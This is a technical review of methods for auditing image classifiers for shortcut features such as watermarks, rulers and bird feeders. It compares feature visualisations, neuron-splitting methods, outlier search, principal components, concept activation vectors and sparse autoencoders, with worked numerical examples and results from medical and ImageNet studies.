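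Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the more basic assumption that a network processes a visualisation as it processes photographs. They used an ordinary, unmanipulated InceptionV1 and generated a visualisation for each class score, where it is clear what the unit should respond to. They then compared the activations for visualisations and photographs in every layer. A value of 1 means that the visualisation of "cat", for example, resembles cat photographs as much as those resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

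So the optimiser had found an image that produces a high class score, but by a largely different route through the network. Such an image can still be a useful clue, as Singla and Feizi's cougar and wires showed, but it is poor evidence that a neuron responds to nothing else. The test covered one network and one standard way of generating visualisations, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that passing it wouldn't be enough to make a method trustworthy.

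Their mathematical result is more general. Treat a neuron as a function *f* that gives each image a number, and suppose that the visualisation is perfect, so the auditor knows the images with the highest and lowest values of *f*, and both values. How well can the auditor predict *f* for a new image? Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than half the range:

|*f*(*x*) − guess| ≤ (*f*max − *f*min) ÷ 2

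One theorem shows that no rule for predicting a neural-network unit's activation from its visualisation can guarantee an error smaller than half the activation range. For any unit and any such rule, there is another unit with exactly the same visualisation on which the rule is off by at least that much. A second theorem shows that an auditor can't even be sure of telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

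The dog neuron can look just like a pure dog detector, which responds with 10 to the same dog and with 0 to everything else, including watermarks. If both neurons respond most strongly to the same picture of a dog and most weakly to the same blank picture, their visualisations are identical, and an auditor could not tell from those images which neuron has the shortcut.

Assuming that the neuron is simple helps little, because the guarantee fails even if *f* is just a weighted sum of two or more pixels plus a constant. The image that maximises such a sum sets every positively weighted pixel to its maximum, so it shows which pixels raise the sum but not how much each one matters. Geirhos and colleagues found a full guarantee only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input, neither of which describes a neuron in an image classifier. These are worst-case results,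 so they don't establish how often visualisations mislead people. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real images. They also show that someone with access to a model can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

### Splitting a neuron into purer parts

Several groups have tried to keep the neuron as the unit of inspection and split it when it responds to more than one concept. They mostly assume that different concepts activate a neuron through different pathways. If both lipsticks and boars activate it, lipsticks should do so through different neurons in the layer below than boars do.

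PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, works as follows. For each of a neuron's 100 top images, it calculates how much every neuron in the layer below contributed:

contribution of lower neuron *i* = (activation of *i*) × (change in the upper neuron per unit of *i*)

This gives a list of contributions for each image, and a clustering algorithm divides the lists into two or more groups. Each group becomes a "virtual" neuron with its own set of top images, and PURE assigns any later image to the group with the most similar list. The researchers used CLIP to check whether image patches had similar representations within a group and different ones across groups. PURE separated the patches better than clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer did, and nearly as well as clustering the patches directly with DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder.

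PURE would miss the watermark here because all 100 images it clusters show dogs. Its two groups might be long-haired and short-haired dogs. It would assign a watermarked carton to whichever group had the more similar contributions, even though the carton's contributions would look quite different from a dog's. This weakness comes from the choice of images rather than from the clustering. If PURE were also given the carton images that activate the neuron, it would have 20 watermarked pictures, and the watermark would be easy to spot.

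Looking at more top images helps only if there are enough of them. Foote applies a similar clustering to GPT2-small, using examples that reach at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation. He takes the first 100 that qualify instead of the strongest 100, to get more variety. This helps find rare behaviours but not weak ones, so the watermark, at 40% of the maximum, would still be excluded. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), also for language models, samples 1,000 texts from the top 1% of activations and sorts them into five groups. In the image example, the top 1% is 500 pictures of dogs, so sampling from it would also miss the watermark.

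Dreyer and colleagues had to fix the number of groups in advance. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering method that sets the number of concepts for each neuron automatically, and compares mixed neurons across convolutional networks and transformers. The automatic count avoids splitting a pure dog neuron into two arbitrary halves. But the method can find only concepts that appear in the images it receives. It would recover the watermark if those images included some that activate the neuron more weakly, and would otherwise report a single concept.

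*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) goes further than PURE by building the split into the network. It also starts from the neuron's strongest responses and clusters the contributions from the layer below, but without a preset number of clusters. It then replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster and divides the incoming weights among them. If a lower neuron contributes clearly more to one cluster, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight from that neuron. Otherwise, the subunits share it equally. The parts always add up to the original weights, so the network's outputs don't change.

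On DINOv2, the subunits' top images were much more alike than those of the original neurons, with a coherence score of 64.9 against 36.2. The best sparse autoencoder scored 56.9, and using its reconstruction lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%, whereas DUNE left accuracy unchanged. Bağcı and colleagues also tested how well a single concept predicts each subunit over the whole dataset, and DUNE again did best. However, a neuron can do well on that kind of test and still contain a rare shortcut, as the correlation of 0.98 for "dog face" shows.

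DUNE could even make the watermark harder to detect. It assumes that all of a neuron's concepts appear among its strongest responses. If those responses are all to dogs, and the algorithm finds two kinds of dog, the lower-layer neurons that detect the watermark contribute almost nothing to either cluster. DUNE would then split their weights equally between the two dog subunits, so a watermark would raise each subunit by 2 instead of raising the single neuron by 4. The network's outputs would stay the same and still depend on the shortcut, but the cue would be weaker in each unit that an auditor inspects, and the units' top images would look cleaner.

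The method of Hesse and colleagues has a better chance because it starts with classes rather than top images. A channel is a candidate for splitting if it contributes a large enough share of the class score on enough training images in each of two classes. For each class, the researchers then average the contributions that the channel receives from the layer below. If the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5, they treat the channel as mixed. One ResNet-50 channel contributed to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47.

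They replace such a channel with two new ones, each without the connections that mainly contribute to the other concept. Across all the mixed channels they found in that layer, the new channel for a concept responded to its own class with 114% or 125% of the original activation, and to the other class with −9% or −21%. A third, residual channel corrects for the overlap between the two, so that all three together reproduce the original activation exactly.

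The dog neuron would qualify if the method compared a breed of dog with "carton" and enough cartons had the watermark. If 40% of them had it, whether the neuron qualified would depend on the threshold the researchers set. At 2%, the method would almost certainly skip the class. If the neuron did qualify, the top images for the new carton channel would show watermarks, and the auditor could find the shortcut without having suspected it. The method needs class labels, and because it only compares averages between classes, it can't separate a mane from a photographer's tag when both belong to "horse".

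The residual channel deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose someone splits the dog neuron between two breeds. The lower neurons that detect the watermark matter to neither breed, so they stay connected to both new channels and to the residual one. A watermark would then activate the residual channel, with no activity from dog features to hide it. Hesse and colleagues found almost no activity in this channel and argue that it doesn't necessarily need an explanation. But they measured it only on images of the two classes in each split, where a cue from a third class would rarely appear.

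## What have neuron audits found in real networks, and what did they miss?

Neuron-level audits have found real shortcuts in widely used image classifiers, mostly ones that a neuron responds to more strongly than anything else. The reasons they miss other shortcuts are harder to determine. A neuron may respond to both the shortcut and something harmless, but an audit can also miss a shortcut that a single neuron represents cleanly if it doesn't inspect that neuron.

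### Watermark detectors in standard networks

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, searched for neurons that differ from the rest of their layer. A watermark detector has little in common with detectors of fur or wheels, so it should stand out. Their method compares neurons by how they respond to each other's feature visualisations, so it needs no photographs. That helps when the training data is secret. One neuron in CLIP, for example, responds to Star Wars. Its visualisation shows this, but ImageNet photographs suggest a wrong label because ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures.

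For each neuron *i*, the method generates a few visualisations and records the average activation of every neuron in the layer on them. The result is a list *r*ᵢ with one number per neuron. The distance between neurons *i* and *j* depends on the angle between their lists:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = √(1 − cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)) ÷ √2

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0.71 if they are perpendicular. An outlier-detection algorithm then flags the most isolated neurons, and a person looks at their visualisations.

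To test outlier detection, the researchers trained a ResNet18 network on 200 classes of small photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether the method picked out the ten digit outputs. The distance measure and algorithm they later used in their audits scored an AUROC of 0.87, while the same distance measure with four other algorithms scored between 0.61 and 0.87. This test was fairly easy because each output stands for one class by design, so it gives little evidence about neurons that mix concepts.

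Bykov and colleagues applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and flagged about 1% of them. One of these, neuron 154, had visualisations with marks resembling Chinese characters. To test it, the researchers pasted seven random Chinese characters into copies of 998 ImageNet photographs. Neuron 154 distinguished the copies from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. Its nearest neighbours by the distance measure had the next-highest AUROCs, and the researchers identified a cluster of seven neurons that are sensitive to such watermarks.

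When the researchers fed these neurons' visualisations back into the network, it mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Others had already reported that ImageNet classifiers associate Chinese watermarks with cartons. The classifications are good evidence that the neurons affect those classes, but they come from synthetic images. A more direct test would be to ablate the neurons while the network classifies ordinary watermarked photographs.

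The same search found Chinese-character detectors in two more standard networks, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. In DenseNet121 it also found neuron 427, which detects Latin text with an AUROC of 0.84. That neuron still scored 0.81 after the researchers retrained the whole network on chest X-rays. A shortcut in a general-purpose network can therefore persist in a medical one, where text on an X-ray may reveal the hospital.

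An auditor could have found these neurons without DORA, though, by going through all 512, because watermarked photographs were among the top-activating images of neuron 154 and its neighbours. DORA's main contribution was a shortlist, and which neurons it catches depends on the list's length. At a threshold of 1%, the method missed the Latin-text neuron in DenseNet121, which appeared only when the researchers flagged 35 of the 1,024 neurons.

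Searching for unusual neurons also fails when the shortcut is common. In a CLIP network, the method flagged six of 2,048 neurons. One detected white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural concepts. Bykov and colleagues didn't identify any of the six as a text detector, although Kauffmann and colleagues later showed that CLIP relies on text in images. Text detectors may be too common in CLIP to count as unusual. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss undesired behaviour that is widespread in a layer, and that it doesn't account for neurons that respond to several concepts. It would probably group the dog-and-watermark neuron from the previous section with ordinary dog neurons.

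### Searching a layer by text

With a vision-language model, an auditor can search neurons much as one searches a photo library. In SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, a program collects each neuron's top-activating images, usually 30, and crops them to the part that matters for the neuron. A model such as CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of those vectors represents the neuron. The auditor types a word such as "watermark", which CLIP turns into a vector of the same kind. The program then ranks the neurons by

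score = cos(word, neuron) − cos(empty text, neuron)

In a ResNet50, this search found neurons for watermarks and other text laid over images. The auditor has to think of the word to search for, but the method can also list neurons that matter for a class and match none of the expected labels. These neurons can reveal unexpected shortcuts. For the class "ox", they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which appear in ImageNet's ox pictures.

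Dreyer and colleagues then tested some of these cues by generating pictures that contained them but no ox. When the pictures showed only one cue (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the network's "ox" score separated them from real ox photographs with an AUROC above 0.98. With all three cues in each picture, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the pictures. Each cue alone was therefore a weak shortcut, which an auditor couldn't have known from the neurons' labels.

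SemanticLens also gives each neuron a polysemanticity score. A clustering algorithm splits the vectors of the neuron's top images into two groups, and the program adds up the vectors in each group to get *s*₁ and *s*₂. With two groups, the score reduces to

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(*s*₁, *s*₂)

The polysemanticity score is one minus the cosine between the two groups' sums. If one group shows lipsticks and the other boars, and the cosine is 0.2, the score is 0.8. If both groups show dogs and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 0.1. In a study with more than 200 participants, the scores correlated well with people's judgements. By this measure, the narrow ResNet18 was more polysemantic than wider ResNets, as expected if each neuron in a narrower layer has to represent more features.

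But both the score and the text search depend entirely on the top images, so neither would reveal the watermark in the dog-and-watermark neuron.

The medical audit in the same paper is a more demanding test because the researchers also tried to remove the shortcuts. They trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions, then searched the 512 neurons in the last layer before the class scores, using labels that included medical signs, such as a ragged border, and artefacts known from earlier work, such as rulers and hair. They found neurons for measurement scales, blue band-aids and reddened skin. Attribution showed that the network treated reddened skin and band-aids as strong evidence against melanoma, and used rulers slightly more as evidence for melanoma than against it.

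The researchers then removed 40 neurons they had labelled as artefact detectors. Separately, they removed pictures with artefacts from the training data, pasted artefacts onto random pictures, and retrained the network. Both remedies slightly improved accuracy on pictures without artefacts (for melanoma, from 71.4% to 72.8%). But removing the neurons only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to artefacts pasted into test pictures, while retraining reduced it a lot.

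This suggests that many other neurons, whose top images showed something else, also responded to the artefacts. The training had included a penalty that encourages sparse activations. Dreyer and colleagues found that such a penalty makes neurons less polysemantic, so the conditions favoured a neuron-level audit.

Their most striking result is less clear evidence. After the removal, a red tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. If the network treated red skin as evidence against melanoma, the tint should have made it more likely to classify those pictures correctly. The tint also blends every pixel with a uniform pink, which lowers the lesion's contrast by 30%, so some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to the shortcut.

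### Single neurons against principal components on ImageNet

On ImageNet, we can compare a neuron-level audit with a search through combinations of neurons. Singla and Feizi inspected the five most important neurons for each class, while Neuhaus and colleagues inspected directions they calculated separately for each class.

Both methods start from the same numbers. Let *φ*(*x*) be the activations of the last layer before the class scores, and *w*ₖ the weights from that layer to the score for class *k*. Multiplying them entry by entry gives

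*ψ*ₖ(*x*) = *w*ₖ ⊙ *φ*(*x*)

Entry *j* of *ψ*ₖ(*x*) is the contribution of neuron *j* to the class score, which Singla and Feizi averaged to rank the neurons. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to find out how the entries vary together. PCA first finds the direction along which *ψ*ₖ varies most between the class's training images, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most of what remains, and so on. If *v*ₗ is the *l*-th direction, with length 1, its contribution to the class score is

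*α*ₗ(*x*) = (sum of the entries of *v*ₗ) × (*v*ₗ · (*ψ*ₖ(*x*) − average *ψ*ₖ))

All the contributions *α*ₗ(*x*) together, plus a constant, give the class score again, so nothing is lost.

Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the score for "hummingbird" whenever a bird feeder is present, and nothing else varies. PCA gives both neurons an entry of about 0.71 in the first direction. The entries add up to 1.41, and a feeder moves *ψ*ₖ by 1.41 along the direction, so *α* rises by 1.41 × 1.41 = 2. One component now has the whole effect that was split between two neurons. Similarly, a component along the shortcut in the 100-neuron example would have an effect of 10.

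The network had 2,048 neurons in this layer, so PCA gave 2,048 components per class, too many to inspect. The researchers took the 128 that varied most and generated a visualisation for each, starting from a plain grey image. They kept the ten whose visualisations the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. For each of these, a machine-learning researcher looked at the visualisation, five top training images and their heatmaps. The researcher labelled a component spurious if the visualisation showed mainly something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all 1,000. A second person removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

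Singla and Feizi's approach found more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes according to Neuhaus and colleagues. But it missed the bird feeders for "hummingbird", the graffiti for "freight car" and the plants for "koala". Each of these was enough to make several classifiers predict the class in pictures without the bird, train or animal.

The two totals aren't directly comparable. The teams used different networks, and one inspected ten components per class while the other inspected five neurons. Singla and Feizi's workers mainly judged whether a heatmap lay outside the main object. Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only harmful features, so they required the visualisation to show the cue even when it started from a grey image. This stricter rule explains at least part of their lower total.

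The choice of network doesn't explain the misses. When Neuhaus and colleagues tested Singla and Feizi's own network, it also relied on feeders, graffiti and plants. They then compared that network's top five components with its top five neurons. This is the fairest comparison of the two, because the network and the number of items are the same. For "hummingbird", the neurons showed similar pictures and none revealed the feeder, while the components showed different kinds of picture. Across classes, the components were generally more varied and led to more spurious features than the neurons did, even under Singla and Feizi's looser criteria.

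This result could occur even if every neuron detected only one thing. Suppose five neurons each detect a different part of a hummingbird and each add 2 to the class score in every picture. A sixth detects only feeders and adds 5 when one is present. Neuhaus and colleagues could see a feeder in 15% of the class's training pictures, so the sixth neuron would add 0.75 on average. If the auditor ranks neurons by average contribution, it comes last and is never inspected. It would come first in a ranking by variation, because its contribution switches between 0 and 5 while the others stay at 2.

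The five bird neurons are also redundant. They respond to similar pictures and fill the whole shortlist, whereas PCA would merge neurons that rise and fall together into one component. An auditor inspecting single neurons could get some of the same benefit by ranking them by variance and skipping near-duplicates. The comparison covers only the top five neurons, so the real network may well have had a usable feeder neuron further down the list.

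Some neurons also seem polysemantic. Neuhaus and colleagues note that Singla and Feizi's labels sometimes make the same neuron a core feature for one class and a spurious feature for another, although the images look quite different. This is likely when 1,000 classes share 2,048 neurons. But it doesn't show that polysemanticity caused the misses, and the ranking and the redundancy seem enough to explain why the feeder was missed.

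PCA doesn't solve superposition either. For any one class it only changes the basis, so it gives no more directions than there are neurons, and those directions must be perpendicular in *ψ*ₖ. Even without superposition, one component can combine two cues that usually occur together. The method avoids part of this problem by running PCA separately for each class, so a direction that is useful for "hummingbird" doesn't have to be useful for "ox".

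### How much of the reliance the components explain

The researchers also built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of their spurious features. For each feature, it has 75 photographs that show the cue but not the class object. The score is an AUROC, which measures how well the network's probability for the class separates ordinary test pictures of the class from these photographs. A network that ignores the cue should score close to 1.

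Their own robust ResNet50 scored 0.630 on average, and Singla and Feizi's scored 0.651. ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more accurate network trained on the same 1,000 classes, scored 0.803, and versions of it trained on more data scored higher. The robust networks scored low partly because of how the team chose the pictures. They ranked candidates by the components of their own robust network, and accepted a picture only if at least two of four classifiers, one of which was that network, misclassified it. Robust networks are also less accurate, at around 57%, so they assign lower probabilities to real pictures of the class, which lowers the score even without a shortcut.

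Spurious ImageNet isn't a fair test of which audit finds more, because its 100 features come from the PCA audit. It can't include a shortcut that only the neuron audit found. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that the set may be biased towards the features they found.

The team's method, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious component's contribution to the class score whenever that contribution is positive. This raised their robust network's score on the test set from 0.630 to 0.763 and reduced its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The improvement shows that the components carry part of the shortcuts. But the repaired network still scored far below a perfect 1, even though the audit itself had found the cues being tested.

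SpuFix also works on networks that nobody has audited. For each spurious component, the method finds the direction in the new network that varies most closely with it across the class's training images. Singla and Feizi's network improved from 0.651 to 0.764, almost the same gain as in the original network, but ConvNeXt-L improved only from 0.803 to 0.819. A direction that captures a shortcut well in one network may capture only a small part of it in another.

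### Mapping neurons in medical networks

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding shortcuts in medical networks. Some of the cues behind these shortcuts were already in the data, and the team inserted others into pictures of a single class.

| Images | Cue | Source | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Band-aid | Already present | Benign lesions |
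| Skin lesions | Ruler or skin marker | Already present | Malignant lesions |
| Skin lesions | Black circle, as from a microscope | Inserted | Melanoma |
| Digestive tract | Insertion tube | Already present | No abnormality |
| Digestive tract | Timestamp | Inserted | Disease |
| Chest X-rays | Pacemaker | Already present | Enlarged heart |
| Chest X-rays | Higher brightness | Inserted | Enlarged heart |

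They also inserted static noise into heart recordings. For the images they used VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

Two of the approaches use the same table, which has a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Each cell contains the neuron's relevance, meaning its contribution to the prediction for that image. One approach compares rows to group images for which the network used similar neurons, and the other compares columns to group neurons that the network used for similar images. For the second approach, the researchers plotted the layer's neurons on a two-dimensional map and looked for small, isolated groups. They also tried DORA, which makes a map from activations.

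In a ResNet50 trained on skin lesions, both maps of neurons showed rulers. The activation-based map also showed white hair, and the relevance-based map showed a bluish tint. Grouping the images by the neurons' relevances found rulers and the black circle, whereas grouping them by their heatmaps found the circle but not the rulers, which appear in different places from image to image. SemanticLens had found ruler neurons in a VGG-16 trained on the same collection. Neuron-level audits thus seem able to find cues like rulers in more than one kind of network.

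Brightness in the chest X-rays, by contrast, wasn't clearly visible on the map of neurons, but clustering the explanations of individual images made it easy to detect. Pahde and colleagues attribute its poor visibility on the map to neurons whose concepts are hard to interpret. Brightness affects the whole image, so it could change many neurons slightly without giving any of them a recognisable theme. That would resemble a shortcut spread over many neurons, but the researchers didn't measure how many neurons carried it. Alternatively, some neurons may have responded strongly to brightness without people being able to tell from the example images.

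The timestamps and the static noise caused another problem because they were dominant cues, which may not stand out as outliers. For such cues, the researchers recommend PCX, a method that sorts a class's images into a few typical patterns of reasoning, so that a shortcut can appear as one of the normal patterns. The search rule fails here because it assumes that shortcuts are unusual, not because neurons are polysemantic.

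Redundancy helps these maps because several neurons for the same cue can form a visible cluster. Pahde and colleagues say the approach assumes such duplicates exist. In Singla and Feizi's ranking, by contrast, similar neurons crowded others out of the top five. A layer with one clean neuron per concept would be ideal for reading neurons one by one, but its map might have no clusters.

At least one method detected every cue in the study. But the researchers knew which cues they had inserted and which artefacts others had reported, so the result is weaker evidence of how well an auditor would do with an unfamiliar dataset.

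### The best neuron against a labelled direction

Pahde and colleagues then compared how well a single neuron and a concept activation vector (CAV) can represent a cue. To obtain the CAV, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the cue from a layer's activations. The classifier's weights form the direction *h*, and the score for a new image is *h* · *a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the list of activations in the layer. The single-neuron method uses just one entry of that list. They chose the best neuron for each cue on a validation set and tested both methods on unseen images, in several layers of VGG16 and ResNet50.

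They measured the rankings by AUROC and by average precision. To calculate average precision, one goes down the ranking, notes at each affected image what share of the images so far are affected, and averages these shares. The two measures can differ widely when a cue is rare. The dog-and-watermark neuron has an AUROC of about 0.95, but an auditor going down its ranking would see 2,500 harmless dog pictures before the first of the 500 watermarks, so its average precision is only about 0.09.

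CAVs generally ranked the affected images better than the best single neurons. The best layer depended on the cue. CAVs could detect pacemakers in layers near the output but not in earlier ones. For rulers, the researchers used a CAV taken after the third of ResNet50's four blocks. When they used CAVs to locate cues within images, middle layers worked best for timestamps and earlier ones for the black circle. Singla and Feizi, like Neuhaus and colleagues, inspected only the last layer before the class scores, where some cues may be harder to detect.

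A CAV should do at least about as well as a single neuron, because its weights can be 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others. Its advantage on unseen images shows that other neurons carry additional useful information. There are two different possible reasons for this.

The first is redundancy. Suppose four neurons all detect rulers, and a ruler raises each neuron's activation by one standard deviation of its random variation. Each neuron alone has an AUROC of 0.76. If the variations are independent, averaging the four neurons halves the noise and raises the AUROC to 0.92. None of these neurons responds to a second concept, and an auditor who looked at any one of them would have a fair chance of finding rulers among its top images.

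The other reason is that a CAV can subtract out the other features a neuron responds to. In the dog-and-watermark example, a second neuron responds with 4 to dogs and 0 to watermarks. Subtracting 2.5 times the second neuron's response from the first's gives 0 for dogs and 4 for watermarks, which raises the AUROC from 0.95 to 1 and the average precision from 0.09 to 1. An auditor who looked at either neuron would see only dogs. The CAV's advantage here comes entirely from polysemanticity.

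Pahde and colleagues name both redundancy and polysemanticity as weaknesses of single neurons, but their comparison doesn't separate the two. The weights of the CAVs could hint at which is at work: similar positive weights on several neurons would suggest copies, and large negative weights would suggest the removal of unwanted concepts. This evidence would be weak, though, because other patterns in the data can distort the direction such a classifier learns, even when it predicts the cue well, according to work the researchers cite.

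The comparison tests how well the layer represents the feature, not whether an auditor could discover it, because the researchers needed labelled images both to fit the CAV and to choose the best neuron. An ordinary neuron-level audit has no such labels, so an auditor could at best hope to find that same neuron. If it ranks affected images badly, no single neuron in the layer will give a clean signal, however carefully the auditor inspects them. Even a neuron that ranks them well is one among hundreds, and the auditor still has to notice it and recognise what it detects.

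A CAV can't find an unsuspected cue on its own either, but it can help an auditor find more examples of a cue once a few are known. Pahde and colleagues propose starting with a few affected images from one of the clustering methods, fitting a first CAV and then inspecting the images with the highest scores. When they ranked images labeled as having no ruler or pacemaker, those near the top did contain one. The auditor corrects the labels, fits the CAV again and repeats the process. If the first search finds no examples, the auditor needs directions that don't depend on labels, which sparse autoencoders are supposed to provide.

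## How does an audit with sparse dictionary features work, and what has it found?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from a layer's activations alone, without labels for any cue. The auditor runs many images through the network, records the layer's activations, and trains the SAE to reproduce them. The network doesn't change. Researchers usually call each dictionary entry a feature.

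### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *x* be the list of *d* activations for one image. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns *x* into *f* feature activations, where *f* is usually much larger than *d*. In the common top-k form it is

*a* = TopK(*W*enc(*x* − *b*))

*W*enc is a learned matrix and *b* a learned list of constants. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each remaining activation *a*ᵢ by that feature's direction *v*ᵢ and adds up the results, so that

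*x* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *b* + *ε*

The error *ε* is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training makes it as small as possible on average.

If every feature could be active at once, a dictionary with more entries than neurons could reproduce *x* perfectly in endless ways, and the directions would have no reason to match concepts. TopK prevents this by limiting the number of active features directly. An older form uses a ReLU in the encoder and adds a penalty on the size of the activations, called an L1 penalty, to the quantity that training minimises:

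‖*ε*‖² + *λ* Σ |*a*ᵢ|

A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

The 100-neuron shortcut shows why this can help. A watermark of strength 10 adds 1 to each of the 100 neurons. If the dictionary contains only the 100 harmless features and *k* is 5, the SAE can reproduce the rise in only five neurons, which leaves a squared error of 95. If the dictionary also has an entry with 0.1 for every neuron, that entry alone, with an activation of 10, removes the whole error. The extra entry also reduces the L1 penalty, from 100*λ* for a hundred activations of 1 to 10*λ* for one activation of 10. An auditor who opens the new entry's top images should see watermarks, because a harmless feature at strength 5 moves the layer by only 0.5 along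 that direction.

An SAE can also separate the two concepts in the dog-and-watermark neuron. That neuron responds with 10 to a dog's face and 4 to a watermark, while its partner responds with 4 to the face and 0 to the watermark. With *k* = 1, the SAE can reproduce both pairs of responses only if it has one direction for dogs and another for watermarks. The encoder can compute the watermark feature by subtracting the response to dogs, as a concept activation vector does, but it doesn't need labelled watermarks.

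This depends on the choice of *k*. With *k* = 2, the two neurons would reproduce every image just as well, so training would not favor separating dogs from watermarks. It also depends on the second neuron. If only the first neuron responded to either concept, both concepts would lie along the same direction and differ only in strength.

Researchers usually try several values of *k* and several dictionary sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained 32 SAEs for each of two image encoders, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. For both encoders, the largest dictionary, with 8,192 entries, gave the best compromise between interpretable and useful features. Among the SAEs with this dictionary size, those with fewer active features had cleaner features but kept less of the information needed to recognise anatomy.

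By contrast, Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, found that larger dictionaries of a related kind reproduced the network better, but their features were less clean. They chose a dictionary of 6,144 features. The two results may not conflict, because Wesp and colleagues scored each SAE by its ten cleanest features, and a larger dictionary has more candidates for the top ten.

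A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the features mean anything. Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on an encoder with random weights. The best of these reproduced 91.5% of the variance, about as much as the SAEs for the trained version of that encoder (89.0% to 94.1%), but the features from the random encoder were of little use for recognising anatomy.

### Auditing CLIP with 30,000 features

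After training the SAE, the auditor labels its features, estimates how much each contributes to the network's answers, flags the suspicious ones and ablates them. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, applied most of these steps to several versions of CLIP. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer. It splits the picture into patches and processes them alongside a class token, an extra item that gathers information from the whole picture. The researchers used ImageNet photographs to train top-k SAEs, with 30,000 features and *k* = 64, on the class token after the last block.

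They labelled each feature the way SemanticLens labels neurons, by comparing its top-activating images with a list of words. The list came from ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with many more classes.

To classify a picture, CLIP compares its representation with the representation of a text such as "hummingbird". The score *y* is the cosine between the two. The researchers estimated the contribution of feature *j* as activation times gradient:

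*R*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ × (change in *y* per unit of *a*ⱼ)

This approximates how much the score would fall if the auditor set the feature to zero. A single backward pass gives the estimate for all features, whereas actually setting each one to zero would take a separate run per feature.

For CLIP, *R*ⱼ is approximately proportional to

*a*ⱼ × (match between feature and text − *y* × match between feature and image)

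where each match is a cosine. Suppose *y* is 0.25, and a feature has a match of 0.1 with the text and 0.5 with the image. The difference is 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025, so the feature lowers the score even though it points slightly towards the text. It pulls the picture's representation towards something that fits the text less well than the rest of the picture does. A shortcut list based only on the match with the text would wrongly count this feature as evidence for the class.

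Dreyer and colleagues tested the estimates by deleting up to ten features from each of 5,000 pictures, starting with the features estimated to contribute most to the score. The scores fell faster than when they deleted features in order of activation or match with the text alone. In the two largest models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the score or even lowered it. Averaged contributions were also much less accurate when calculated on random pictures instead of pictures of the relevant class, so an auditor has to choose the reference pictures carefully.

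Most of the features were hard to interpret. In one of the larger models, 17,455 features were active often enough to study. The researchers measured how similar each feature's top 20 images looked, and most features scored low. Features with stronger activations tended to score higher (correlation 0.75). This helps an auditor to the extent that strongly activating features are also the influential ones, but a shortcut with a weak effect could easily be among the thousands of features that are hard to interpret.

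The features received 5,363 different labels, against fewer than 500 for principal components, and they were also more diverse than the neurons. Part of this advantage is automatic, because neither the neurons nor the principal components of a 1,024-neuron layer could have had more than 1,024 labels.

### Two ways to flag a feature

The first flag marks features that contribute a lot but match none of the expected labels. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to the whole dictionary by selecting features that activated strongly, as a stand-in for contribution, and fit the ImageNet-21k names poorly. These included features for clip art, game graphics, maps of US states, image captions, car logos and watermarks. An auditor could find the watermark feature this way without ever having thought of watermarks. But a poor match only shows that a concept is missing from the list. If the list includes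 "bird feeder", a feeder feature will match it well and won't be flagged, even if the network uses feeders as evidence for hummingbirds.

The second flag compares a feature's contribution in a new picture with its usual contribution in pictures of the class:

*z* = (contribution in the new picture − average contribution) ÷ standard deviation

The researchers calculated each feature's average and standard deviation from about 200 pictures per class. They then looked at pictures of other things that CLIP scored highly for that class, and flagged any feature with a *z* above 3. A person reviewed the flagged features.

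This rule works best for cues that are rare within the class. Suppose a cue adds a fixed amount to the score in a share *p* of the class's pictures and nothing in the others. In a picture that shows the cue without the class, *z* is √((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*), which exceeds 3 only if *p* is below 10%. The photographer's tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so its *z* would be 2, and the rule would miss it. Feeders were visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures, which gives a *z* of 2.4. A feeder would have to add about a fifth more to the score than usual for *z* to reach 3, which could happen if it fills more of the picture when no bird is there.

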